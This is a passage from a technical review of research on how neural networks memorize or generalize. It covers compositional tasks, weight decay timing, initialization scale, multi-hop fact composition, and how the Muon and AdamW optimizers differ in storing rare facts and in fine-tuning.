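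In a small test, Ghosal and colleagues trained models on 100 children's stories repeated 128 times each and 20,000 stories that appeared once. An ordinary model predicted the repeated stories almost perfectly. In another model, sinks made up 30% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers. Deleting the sinks raised the loss on the repeated stories to about 66% of its level in a model that had not memorized them, so some memorization remained in the shared neurons. The model with sinks predicted new stories about as well as the ordinary model, and better than a model trained without the repeated stories.

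They then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on mostly ordinary web text. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. The models still benefited from the repetition, so the shared neurons had learned something from the repeated stories beyond their exact wording.

The method needs the identifying numbers to be mostly consistent. In the small test, it still worked when 10% of the repetitions had a wrong number, but it was much less effective at isolating memorization at 50%. It targets word-for-word recall, which differs from the lookup tables that models can learn for arithmetic. A model that cannot recite a passage may still use memorized patterns to answer a reasoning problem.

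## When do transformers learn to compose steps instead of memorizing combinations?

When a task combines several familiar steps, a network can learn the steps and apply them one after another, or it can memorize the result of each combination. The anchor-function task distinguishes the two. Each input is a key followed by two symbols called anchors. Each anchor stands for a fixed operation, and the right answer is the result of applying both operations to the key. The network trains on only some pairs of anchors and is tested on the remaining pairs, whose individual anchors it has already seen.

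*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) uses random permutations as the operations, so each anchor reshuffles the keys in its own fixed way. With four keys, for example, anchor A might turn 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 0, 3 and 1, while anchor B swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. For the input (1, A, B), A turns 1 into 0 and B turns 0 into 1, so the answer is 1. For (1, B, A), B turns 1 into 0 and A turns 0 into 2, so the answer is 2. A network that has learned A and B separately can answer both, but it cannot use stored results for "A then B" to answer "B then A".

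Ali's task had 16 keys and 8 anchors, and the anchors form 64 ordered pairs. Training used 45 of these pairs with every key, for 720 items, and the test used the other 19 pairs, for 304 items. A lookup table must store all 720 training answers, while a network that composes the steps needs at most two 16-entry tables per anchor, one for each step, or 256 entries in total. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

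### The size of the initial weights

In earlier work on this task, *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used four anchors that add 5, add 1, subtract 2 and subtract 8. They trained the model on 14 of the 16 pairs with correct answers. For "subtract 2, then subtract 8", they deliberately trained it on a wrong answer, the key minus 6 instead of the key minus 10, and they left the reverse order out of training.

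The network's output for the reverse order then shows whether it composes the two steps or copies the memorized pair. With a key of 50, composing gives 40 and copying gives 44. Networks with small initial weights tended to compose, while those with larger ones copied. With very large initial weights, deep networks did poorly even on familiar pairs when the keys were new.

The initialization scale is the typical size of the random starting weights. Zhang and colleagues set their standard deviation to

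$$\frac{1}{d^{\,\gamma}}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs to the layer, so a higher γ means smaller weights. With 256 inputs, γ = 0.5 gives 0.063 and γ = 0.8 gives 0.012.

A follow-up paper, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), used correct answers for all training pairs and left out both orders of the two subtractions. At a weight decay of 0.01, two-layer networks with γ = 0.2 did poorly on all new inputs. With γ = 0.5 they handled new keys with pairs seen in training but not unseen pairs, and with γ = 0.8 they handled both. In a larger network, stronger decay also favoured composition.

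One proposed explanation is that small weights have to grow before the network can fit anything, which favours solutions with few parts. A network that composes steps needs only four operations to handle every pair. One that memorizes pairs but ignores their order needs ten mappings, and one that memorizes each input separately needs far more.

### Evidence from inside the network

Zhang and colleagues also traced how information moves through two-layer networks. In a memorizing network, the first layer merged the two anchors into a representation that was the same whichever anchor came first, and the second layer combined it with the key. In a composing network, the first layer brought the key to each anchor separately, and the second layer combined the results.

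The two networks' internal vectors also differed. Subtracting 2 twice from 36 and adding 1 twice to 30 both give 32. In the composing network, the vectors for these two inputs were nearly parallel just before the final step. In the memorizing network, inputs with the same answer had dissimilar vectors, so the last layer had to store many more separate links from vectors to answers.

In the 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues blocked the information from the second anchor. Inputs with the same intermediate result, such as 30 + 5 and 37 − 2, then produced similar outputs in composing networks but mostly not in memorizing ones. This fits a two-step calculation, but a network that sums the key and the two offsets would behave the same way. Ali's version is a stricter test of composition because it uses random permutations, which rule out that shortcut.

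The weights of the composing networks were also simpler. Many neurons in the first layer's query matrix, which helps determine where attention goes, had weights pointing in the same few directions. Zhang and colleagues call this condensation. They measured it by the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. A matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 2, while one with 3 and 1 has a stable rank of about 1.1. The stable rank fell as networks moved from memorizing to composing. The embeddings of the numbers also formed an ordered grid with steps of 3 and 4, which can be combined to give the difference between any two of the four operations.

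All of this is correlational, because small initial weights could cause both condensation and composition without one causing the other.

### The cost to memorization

Zhang and colleagues warn that favouring composition may weaken a network's ability to memorize. They measured this by giving some anchor pairs answers that broke the rule, which the network could only memorize. With larger initial weights (γ = 0.5), the number of exceptions barely affected training time, but with smaller ones (γ = 0.8), each additional exception slowed training.

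The exceptions also made the network slower to learn related pairs whose answers were correct. When "add 5, then add 1" and its reverse had wrong answers, the network took longer to learn "add 5 twice" and "add 1 twice". The experiment measured how fast networks memorize, not how much they can store. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting a language model look up facts in an external database, so its weights can specialize in rules.

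### How much decay, and when

Ali asked whether the timing of weight decay matters, using a two-layer transformer trained with AdamW. The table shows the effect of constant decay, with eight runs per setting. The last column shows how many directions the attention layers' value matrices effectively used a fifth of the way through training. The formula is the one Sager and colleagues used for neurons, applied here to singular values, and its maximum is 64.

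| Weight decay | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Effective directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7% | 42.4 |
| 0.0003 | 68.1% | 38.2 |
| 0.001 | 92.5% | 32.5 |
| 0.003 | 28.1% | 25.6 |
| 0.01 | 10.5% | 21.6 |

Decay was necessary, but it was easy to apply too much. A grid of 36 combinations of decay and initialization scale, with three runs each, showed a similar pattern. Without decay, accuracy was 13–17% at every scale, while the best combination reached 90%. The networks with the fewest effective directions did worst, so more condensation did not always improve composition.

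Ali then applied a decay of 0.004 for only 5,000 of 20,000 steps. With the higher decay applied from step 5,000 to step 10,000, accuracy on unseen pairs was 0.93, compared with 0.91 for a decay of 0.001 throughout. The two accuracies are effectively equal, given three runs each and standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.08.

The total amount of decay, which is the coefficient times the number of steps, was 20 in both cases. It was also 20 in each of these six schedules:

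| Timing | 2,000 steps at 0.01 | 5,000 steps at 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Late | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The same total of decay can therefore lead to either kind of solution.

The change at the early end was abrupt. In a finer sweep, Ali moved the start of the 5,000-step window by 100 steps at a time. Average accuracy was 0.15 when the window started at step 0, 0.61 at step 100 (with large differences between runs), and 0.93 at step 400. By step 400, the network had gone through the 720 training items about 71 times.

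The timing of decay also made a large difference with SGD with momentum. Accuracy was 0.99 with decay in a middle window, 0.32 with an early window and 0.52 with constant decay. In the same comparison, the AdamW accuracies were 0.94, 0.12 and 0.77. Both optimizers could find the composing solution.

The strength of the decay is uncertain. Ali's formula multiplies the coefficient by the learning rate, which was 0.003 for AdamW. A total of 20 would then shrink a weight that received no gradient by only 6% over the whole run, which is hard to reconcile with the large effects in the first table. The code may have left out the learning rate, in which case the same weight would shrink by a factor of about 500 million. If the code followed the formula, SGD had 33 times as much decay per step as AdamW at the same coefficient, because its learning rate was 0.1.

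### Does strong decay at the start do harm?

Ali concludes that a critical window early in training determines whether the network composes or memorizes. On this account, decay applied before the window has no effect because neither solution has developed yet, and decay applied afterward is too late to undo memorization.

The early results don't fit this well. The windows from step 0 to 5,000 and from step 400 to 5,400 share 4,600 steps, so if decay in the first 400 steps had no effect, the first window should work almost as well as the second. Ali's theory puts the start of the critical window at about step 200 to 500, so it also predicts that decay during most of the failed first window should have helped.

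A simpler explanation is that strong decay at the very start is harmful. The early windows that failed used decays of 0.004 and 0.01, while a decay of 0.001 from step 0 worked. A constant decay of 0.003 also mostly failed, although that could be because it lasted so long.

A product of three equal weights shows how the same decay can be harmful early and harmless later. Suppose $w^3$ has to reach a target of 1, and gradient descent on the squared error competes with decay λ:

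$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^2(1-w^3) - \lambda w$$

With λ = 0.2, a weight that starts at 0.1 shrinks to zero because the gradient is too weak to offset the decay. With λ = 0.05, the same weight grows almost to 1. If the weight first grows past about 0.2 without decay, it settles at about 0.92 when λ = 0.2 is applied. These cases match the failed early window, the successful weak decay and the successful later window, in that order.

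In the transformer, strong early decay might likewise erase most of what the network starts with. After the decay stops at step 5,000, the network trains for another 15,000 steps without it, and networks trained without decay memorize. This would explain why early decay gives the same accuracy as no decay.

The three-weight model leaves out attention and normalization, and one of Ali's results doesn't fit it. In the model, smaller weights are more vulnerable to decay, but Ali found that constant weight decay of 0.003 reduced accuracy to the level of memorizing networks when the initialization scale was 0.7 or more.

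The end of the window moved along with the start, so the cause may instead be that decay has to continue past step 5,000. But it would be a coincidence if the critical end point fell exactly where a window starting at step 0 stops. Two further runs would separate the explanations. One would apply strong decay only from step 400 to step 5,000. The other would apply strong decay for the first 400 steps, then switch to the weak constant decay that is known to work.

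Ali's summary lists decay from step 15,000 to 20,000 as no better than none, but the measured accuracy was 0.74, compared with 0.15 without decay. Networks could therefore still learn to compose after 15,000 steps without decay, which contradicts the idea that the outcome is fixed by then. This late learning resembles ordinary grokking. Some networks may have run out of time, since the run ended at step 20,000. Training them for longer would test this.

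With four layers, the late window reached 0.43, almost as high as the middle windows (0.46–0.54), while constant decay reached only 0.15. Results varied widely between runs.

Ali supports the critical window with a proof about a simplified model, but that model cannot do the task. Its composing part multiplies one fixed vector per key by a number that depends on the two anchors, so for a given key, the outputs for all pairs of anchors lie on a single line. Outputs this limited cannot give the many different answers that eight random permutations require.

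### Why the studies disagree about small weights

Zhang and colleagues recommend small initial weights, whereas Ali found moderate ones more reliable. Ali sets the standard deviation to $\gamma/\sqrt d$, so a higher γ means larger weights, the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' scale. With a well-timed window, all 12 runs at γ = 1.1 reached at least 0.84 on unseen pairs. At γ = 0.5, only 8 of 12 got above 0.5, though some reached 0.99.

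Part of the disagreement may come from the different ranges of weights used. In a layer with 64 inputs, Ali's values of γ = 0.5 and γ = 1.1 correspond to about 0.67 and 0.48 on Zhang and colleagues' scale. Their two-layer network that learned to compose used 0.8, which at this width gives weights little more than half as large as Ali's at γ = 0.5. But the difference in range cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Ali's networks composed at scales close to 0.5 on Zhang and colleagues' measure, where Zhang and colleagues' networks memorized pairs.

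Ali also trained networks for less time, using 20,000 steps of 128 items, while Zhang and colleagues' main experiment ran for about 92,000 steps of 2,048 items. Small weights can slow learning, so some of the networks that failed to compose in Ali's experiments might have succeeded with more training. Ali rejects this explanation for γ = 0.5, estimating that the composing solution should be half learned after 640 steps. But that estimate leaves out a division by the learning rate, which would raise it to about 214,000 steps. The corrected formula is also unreliable, since it gives about 84,000 steps at γ = 0.8, where networks learned to compose much sooner. It therefore can't show whether more training would have helped at γ = 0.5.

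The tasks also differ in that additions have a simple structure, such as numbers in an ordered grid, that small weights may help a network find, while random permutations have no such order. Running both tasks with the same network and schedule would show how much this difference matters.

### Modular arithmetic and SCAN

Ali found no critical window in modular addition. With a modulus of 67 and 40% of the pairs in training, a network with constant decay reached 95% held-out accuracy at about step 700. A network with decay only between 10% and 60% of the way through training took about 3,500 steps to reach the same accuracy. Both eventually reached about 100%.

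Some of the extra time was the wait for decay to begin. As on the anchor task, the network did not need decay from the start. Ali tried only this window, so the experiment does not show what would happen if decay were confined to the start or end of training.

On SCAN, a dataset of commands to translate into sequences of actions, the network got no full test sequences right under any decay schedule. The training data showed the command "jump" only on its own, while the test used it in phrases such as "jump twice". The network got 49% of individual output symbols right without decay and 55–57% with it.

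Zhang and colleagues had more success on SCAN, but in their version the command that appeared only on its own in training was "turn left". This is probably easier, because other training commands still contain "left". Small initial weights with strong weight decay worked better than large initial weights with weak decay, both on SCAN and on COGS, a test of interpreting sentences. With 20,000 training examples, both settings scored over 99% on familiar types of COGS sentence but differed clearly on new types. Zhang and colleagues changed initialization and decay together, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

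### Combining two facts

Composition also matters for questions that combine stored facts. If a network has stored the facts that Ann's teacher is Bob and that Bob lives in Rome, it should be able to output where Ann's teacher lives. This requires two lookups, or hops, with Bob as the link between them.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, showed that transformers can learn to compose steps through grokking. They trained an eight-layer network with AdamW on 40,000 invented facts and on answers to some of the two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. The network fitted the training data after about 14,000 training steps, but its accuracy on new questions was then at most 9.2%. That accuracy came close to 100% only after about 50 times as many training steps.

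The network's lower layers found the linking entity, and its upper layers looked up the second fact. The first lookup was in place before grokking, and the second developed during it. This agrees with the efficiency argument of Varma and colleagues. The training set had 7.2 two-hop answers for every fact that could appear in them, so memorizing everything meant storing about 314,000 items. Composing required at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Stronger weight decay also made the network grok sooner.

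The number of two-hop answers per fact determined how fast the network generalized. With 18 answers per fact, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities while keeping this ratio fixed made little difference. Wang and colleagues present this result as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size. For modular addition, though, the two ideas are nearly equivalent, because the rule stays fixed and each extra pair raises the number of examples per part of the rule.

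For 5% of the facts, training included the facts but no two-hop questions that used them. Even after 2 million steps, the network could not combine these facts. Training had never required its upper layers to store a copy of them, so the second lookup failed.

Changing the training data overcame this limit, though training for more steps did not. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) kept the same type of network but also presented each fact with a placeholder in front, which moved the fact to the position of the second hop. In a smaller version of the task, the network then learned to combine facts that had never appeared in two-hop questions. This worked only when training also included the other facts in the new format and two-hop questions about them.

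Adding two-hop questions about the missing facts also works. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a network trained this way needed fewer training steps than one that had grokked and followed the same internal path. The paper's networks reused the same weights in different layers, so both lookups could access the same stored facts. Composition therefore doesn't require a long grokking delay.

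### Longer chains need more data

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues extended the task to three and four hops. They trained a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch. The table shows the smallest number of training questions they tried that gave over 80% accuracy on new questions, in a dataset with 500 entities and 20 relations.

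| Hops | Training questions | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Each extra hop required ten times as many training questions, although these made up a smaller share of all possible questions. No two-hop experiment used fewer than 20,000 questions. Longer chains needed more data because there were more ways to combine relations, not because of their length. When the first two hops of four-hop questions always used the same two relations, 20,000 questions were enough. Training on shorter chains before longer ones also reduced the data needed.

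These figures apply to a fixed training time. With 1 million four-hop questions, accuracy was only 6.3% after 40,000 steps. Wang and colleagues' network needed roughly 700,000 steps, so it would also have appeared to fail at 40,000. Some of the smaller datasets might therefore have been enough with much longer training.

### Unseen combinations in images

Longer training does not always help. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image models to name attributes such as an object's shape, size and colour. They tested the models on images with combinations of attributes absent from training. Almost every model was perfect on familiar combinations, but most did poorly on the hardest test, where an image might share only one attribute value with its closest training example.

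Training for up to 240 times as many steps to look for grokking gave similar results. Giving each attribute its own first layer worked better, raising accuracy on unseen combinations by an average of 23 percentage points while adding only 6–16% more weights.

In this task the network has to keep the attributes separate, whereas in the anchor task it has to apply one operation to the result of another. A feature that mixes shape with size can work perfectly on the training images, and there may be no solution with smaller weights for weight decay to push the network towards.

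*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking in an image version of modular arithmetic, so images themselves do not prevent it. Using four different images for each number instead of one shortened the delay before generalization, while dividing the images into smaller patches lengthened it.

The size of the initial weights can matter for image generators too. Zhang and colleagues trained one on four of the eight combinations of two colours, two shapes and two sizes. When prompted for a small red circle, a combination absent from training, the model drew a small triangle if it had started with the usual initial weights, but drew the circle if it had started with smaller ones. It is an open question whether smaller initial weights would also help the image models that failed after 240 times more training.

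## Do the small-model findings hold in language models?

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. It trains on most of that text only once or a few times, whereas a network learning modular addition trains on the same few thousand pairs again and again. The first time a language model trains on a passage, its loss on that passage is a held-out loss. A long gap between fitting the training data and generalizing is therefore unlikely. Passages that appear on many web pages are an exception, and models often memorize them word for word.

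Language models also have to memorize. No rule gives a person's birthday from their name, so a model that can answer correctly must have stored the date. Predicting most text takes both general rules and stored facts. To continue "The capital of France is", a model needs grammar, some idea of what a capital is, and one stored fact. Held-out accuracy separates rule learning from memorization in modular arithmetic but not in language, so researchers use tests based on shuffled text, invented facts or word-for-word recall instead.

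### Clean and shuffled text

In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Yuxing Liu, Jianyu Wang and Tong Zhang cut 40 million tokens of web text into blocks of 1,024 and shuffled the tokens within about half of the blocks. Grammar and meaning help a network predict the unshuffled blocks. Shuffling removes almost all of these patterns, so the network can reproduce the order of a shuffled block only by memorizing it.

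They trained a version of GPT-2 with 123 million weights on this mixture. They then gave it 128 tokens from the training text and checked whether its next 1, 8 or 16 tokens matched the original exactly.

| | Muon | AdamW | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text, 1 token | 88.9% | 90.1% | 93.4% |
| Clean text, 8 tokens | 44.8% | 49.8% | 60.3% |
| Clean text, 16 tokens | 25.4% | 29.7% | 40.8% |
| Shuffled text, 1 token | 65.0% | 55.8% | 32.9% |
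| Shuffled text, 8 tokens | 12.2% | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| Shuffled text, 16 tokens | 5.2% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Final training loss | 1.143 | 1.440 | 2.310 |

All three networks learned the clean text first, but the Muon network began to recall shuffled text much earlier than the other two. Liu, Wang and Zhang conclude that networks trained with Muon tend to start memorizing before they have fully learned the patterns.

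The scores on clean text reflect memorization as well as learned patterns, because those passages also came from the training set. A network of this size could not continue unseen web text exactly for 16 tokens in 41% of cases, so the SGD network must have memorized a lot of clean text. The table therefore shows that the SGD network mostly memorized text that follows the patterns of language, while the Muon network memorized more of the shuffled text and less of the clean text than the other two. Testing the networks on clean passages from outside the training set would show which had learned more about language.

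The networks had also reached different stages of training. Since all of them learned shuffled text after clean text, a slower optimizer will seem less prone to memorizing at any given step. The SGD network's loss was still twice that of the Muon network, so it might have memorized more shuffled text with further training. Speed cannot explain every difference, though, because the Muon network did worse than the AdamW network on clean text despite its lower loss. Comparing the networks at the same training loss would separate each optimizer's speed from its tendency to memorize.

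The choice of learning rates adds some doubt about the comparison. Each optimizer used whichever of the same four rates gave the best accuracy on clean text, but a shared list can suit one optimizer better than another. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Muon's best rate in fine-tuning was about a third of AdamW's.

The grokking studies left open whether Muon's behaviour comes from the length of its steps or from their direction, and this experiment helps answer that. SGD rescaled each layer's momentum to a fixed length that matched Muon's at the same learning rate, so its steps did not shrink with the gradient. Its network still stored less of the shuffled text than any other optimizer's. A fixed step length is therefore not enough to make a network memorize the way it does with Muon.

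### Do full-rank updates store more?

Liu, Wang and Zhang suggest that Muon's updates store more because they have nearly full rank, while those of AdamW and SGD have low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it has.

This cannot be literally true, because orthogonalization changes the strengths of the directions but not their number, so Muon's update has the same rank as the momentum matrix it starts from. That matrix is unlikely to have low rank. Each training step covered 131,072 positions (256 sequences of 512 tokens), and each position can contribute its own direction, while the hidden matrices of a model this size have at most 768 directions.

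Muon spreads the update more evenly over these directions. If the momentum has singular values 100, 1, 1 and 1, its rank is 4 but its stable rank is barely above 1. Orthogonalization raises the stable rank to 4, so the weights move as far along directions with little support in the data as along the dominant one. After ordinary pretraining on 8 billion tokens, the weights also had a higher average stable rank with Muon (115) than with AdamW (66).

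Even in this form, the explanation concerns speed more than capacity, because many updates that each favour a few directions can add up to a matrix that uses all of them. Liu, Wang and Zhang did not vary the rank or evenness of the updates, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. Experiments could test it by keeping only the strongest directions of each Muon update, or by using the optimizers between SGD and Muon that only partly equalize the directions.

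### A matrix as a store of facts

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, give a more exact account of why even updates help a network store things. They treat a weight matrix as an associative memory, which returns an answer when given a question. A key vector $k_i$ represents the question, such as where the United Nations has its headquarters, and a value vector $v_i$ represents the answer:

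$$W=\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

If the keys have length one and are perpendicular to each other, multiplying $W$ by $k_j$ gives exactly $v_j$, because all the other terms are zero. Each fact then has its own direction in the matrix.

Suppose fact $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the training examples. After one step of gradient descent from zero weights, the right answer's score exceeds every wrong answer's by $\eta p_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This margin is larger for common facts. Muon makes all directions of the update equally strong, so the margin is almost the same for every fact.

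If 20 of 100 facts make up 80% of the examples, each of these common facts appears 16 times as often as each rare one. When a single step of gradient descent is large enough to give the common facts a probability of 99%, the rare ones reach only 1.8%, barely above the 1% of random guessing. With Muon, all 100 facts reach about 99%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues proved that a single step of Adam, simplified to sign updates, can be as balanced as a step of Muon or very uneven, depending on how the facts line up with individual weights. They also extended the result for Muon to many steps. The proofs require at least as many dimensions as facts, but language models store far more facts than they have dimensions.

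### Evidence from rare facts

To test this account, Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 160 million weights to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people. A few people appeared very often in the training data and most appeared rarely. The model reached almost perfect accuracy on the people who appeared often, whether it was trained with Muon, Adam or SGD. On those who appeared rarely, Adam did better than SGD, and Muon did clearly better than Adam.

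They also applied Muon to only some of the matrices and used Adam for the rest. In attention, the query and key matrices determine where information comes from, while the value and output matrices carry it. On ordinary web text, using Muon only for the value, output and feed-forward matrices gave 94% of the reduction in loss from using Muon in full. Using it only for the query and key matrices gave 9%, although these have as many weights as the value and output matrices. The same pattern appeared on the questions about rare people.

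Earlier research had located stored facts in the matrices that benefited most. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) supports this for the feed-forward layers. A 160-million-weight model with frozen attention weights could still memorize about 40 tokens of a passage that recurred every 10,000 examples, roughly 80% as many as a fully trainable model.

But feed-forward layers don't only store facts. They also help compute the sum in modular addition, so lower loss on web text could also come from better computation. Adam may also have been poorly tuned. Its loss on web text was 0.36 higher than Muon's, while the gap was only 0.04 for the GPT-2 models in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, although the text and the length of training differed.

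### When is memorizing the same as learning?

The invented biographies follow no rule, so higher accuracy on rare people means that the network memorized more. The shuffled blocks are similar, since each is an arbitrary sequence with few examples. Memorization counts as knowledge in the biography experiment and as a fault in the shuffled-block experiment, but the update rule receives no information about which items people will want.

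An optimizer that treats weak directions the same as strong ones can also help a network learn a rare rule. In Zhang and Liu's small networks, Muon did best on the rarest type of example, where the label followed a rule. SGD's simplicity bias, by contrast, delays the learning of whatever is weak in the data, whether noise, a fact or a rule. Training on text in which facts, rules and random strings occur equally often would show whether any optimizer favours the rules.

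Storing more of the training data is clearly bad for privacy. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (2026) reports attempts to reconstruct training images from the weights of image classifiers. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the best reconstructions had a similarity score of 0.551 with Muon and 0.229 with SGD, and the score was lowest with Adam. The attack used a different formula for each optimizer, so the scores partly reflect how easy each formula is to invert. They also do not show how much text a language model would leak.

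### Fine-tuning can reverse the ranking

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, so an optimizer's advantage in pretraining matters only if it lasts through fine-tuning. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, the model pretrained with Muon had lower loss on every dataset before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with the same optimizer as in pretraining, it was still clearly ahead on following instructions, slightly ahead on code and slightly behind on mathematics. The comparison included loss on both the new task and the original kind of text, because fine-tuning makes a model forget.

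Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, tested how this depends on the amount of pretraining. They pretrained nearly 600 models with 30 to 600 million weights and made about 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Muon reached a lower pretraining loss at every model size and data budget. But once the pretraining budget was large enough, AdamW gave a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting after fine-tuning. The table shows the smallest budget at which AdamW did better, in pretraining tokens per weight.

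| Model size (weights) | Alpaca (instructions) | GSM8K (mathematics) | MusicPile (music) | StackMathQA (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 160 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 60 million | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 million | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 300 million | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 600 million | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

A common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently is to train on 20 tokens per weight. At 600 million weights, AdamW was ahead by that point on all four datasets. On GSM8K, it was ahead even at 5 tokens per weight, the smallest budget tested.

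Li, Gai and colleagues conclude that AdamW overtakes Muon at smaller budgets as models grow. This holds when the budget is measured in tokens per weight, but not in total tokens. Multiplying the table's figures by the model sizes puts the crossover between 2.4 and 19 billion tokens, and it doesn't fall steadily as models grow. On Alpaca, it rises from 4.8 to 12 billion. Every run used about a million tokens per step, so the reversal may depend on the number of training steps. Repeating some runs with another batch size would test this.

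The table also suggests that Muon's weaker fine-tuning result on mathematics may reflect the pretraining budget rather than a special tendency to memorize instead of learning to reason. The GPT-2 models had seen about 65 tokens per weight. For models of 100 million weights, that is below the crossover on Alpaca, where Muon was ahead, and above it on both mathematics datasets, where Muon was behind.

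To explain the reversal, Li, Gai and colleagues divide the right answer's average lead over the wrong answers by the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores. If the lead is 8 and the standard deviation is 2, the ratio is 4, and small disturbances are unlikely to change the answer. In the language models, this ratio was higher with Muon at small budgets and with AdamW at large ones. Their proof covers a single step of plain gradient descent in an associative memory. When they replaced gradient descent with sign updates, a stand-in for Adam, Muon kept the higher ratio at every budget they tried.

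Another of their experiments fits this explanation poorly. When they added random noise to the weights, the loss rose more in the Muon models at every budget, including those where the ratio was better for Muon. A simpler explanation is that Muon models have a lower loss before a disturbance, but the disturbance raises it more. As the budget grows, this larger increase outweighs the lower starting loss.

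The reversal persisted in most tests that limited forgetting, for example by mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. But every pretraining run used a weight decay of 0.1, so tuning the decay separately for each optimizer might move the crossover.

### Weight decay and repeated text

In modular addition, weight decay removes the lookup table while the training pairs keep recurring, because the circuit now produces their answers. A passage in a language model's training data may never recur, and later updates can erase the model's memory of it.

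Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, inserted benchmark questions into the training text of a 124-million-weight model. The model correctly answered 96% of the questions that appeared 144 times in a run of about 2.5 billion tokens, and 42% of the questions it had not seen. In another run, the repetitions ended early, and the advantage disappeared after about 12.5 billion more tokens.

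They then continued training the model with four strengths of weight decay, changing nothing else. Forgetting took tens of thousands of steps with a decay of 0.1 and about a hundred at the strongest setting. This is direct evidence that decay speeds up forgetting. The direct contribution of an old update shrinks by the same factor as in the delay law, $1-\eta\lambda$ per step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, about 1% of that contribution remains after 153,000 steps.

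The model forgot faster than this product predicts, and it forgot even without weight decay, so training on new text must also overwrite old memories. When Bordt and colleagues kept training on the same 100 million tokens, the model kept some of its advantage on the repeated questions. They warn against applying the results to private data or random strings, which a model may forget differently.

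Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied word-for-word recall in the Pythia models, which have up to 6.9 billion weights. They calculated how simulated training steps would change the loss on 64 memorized passages per model. Weight decay worked against memorization of passages that occurred more than five times, which the models retained only if the passages kept appearing in training. It had little effect on memorized passages that occurred less often. Weight decay opposed memorization less in larger models, and in the largest ones it slightly favoured memorization on average.

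Eichin and colleagues could not vary the weight decay because the Pythia models they studied were already trained. Bordt and colleagues did vary it, but they measured performance on benchmark questions instead of exact recall. Training several models with different decays and testing which passages they can recite would show whether it affects recall. Other training settings matter as well. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that models with a billion weights recited less text when they trained with smaller batches and more steps.

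Stronger weight decay may also help with reasoning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with AdamW, then fine-tuned them on six datasets of worked-out reasoning. With 20 pretraining tokens per weight, the best results came from a decay of 1.0, ten times the usual value. With 140 tokens per weight, the best value was 0.3, even though 0.1 gave a lower pretraining loss. This agrees with the small-model finding that decay can favour general solutions, but Han and colleagues did not test whether the better models stored fewer answers. They suggest that decay helps by making a model easier to retrain.

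### Reports of grokking during pretraining

In the Pythia language models, memorization and generalization developed together, whereas small networks that grok memorize first and generalize much later. By step 10,000, the model with a billion weights predicted more than 80% of the tokens in passages that it could recite at the end of training. Its score on a grammar test levelled off at about the same time. However, Eichin and colleagues chose passages that the finished models had memorized, so their data exclude passages learned early and forgotten later.

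In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) report a delay between memorization and generalization in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. They compared ten checkpoints from a single training run. They counted a passage as memorized once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalization, they briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on mathematics, code and general knowledge. They then paired groups of training passages with similar test questions. In the pairs they show, accuracy rose well after the loss on the passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for harder material.

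They call this local grokking, because each group of data has its own delay. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many specialized subnetworks, and the routes for different passages became more similar after the loss had levelled off. This could mean that the passages increasingly shared computations.

The evidence for grokking is weaker in OLMoE than in modular arithmetic. A low loss on a passage does not show that the model can recite it, and OLMoE could reach a low loss on text it had not yet seen, which is already generalization. The data selection may also have produced part of the delay, because it favored passages the model learned early and questions it answered correctly by the end of training. The model would then learn to answer many of the questions later than it learned the passages, even if the two were unrelated. Pairing the passages with unrelated questions would show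 how much of the delay comes from the selection.

### Large models trained with Muon

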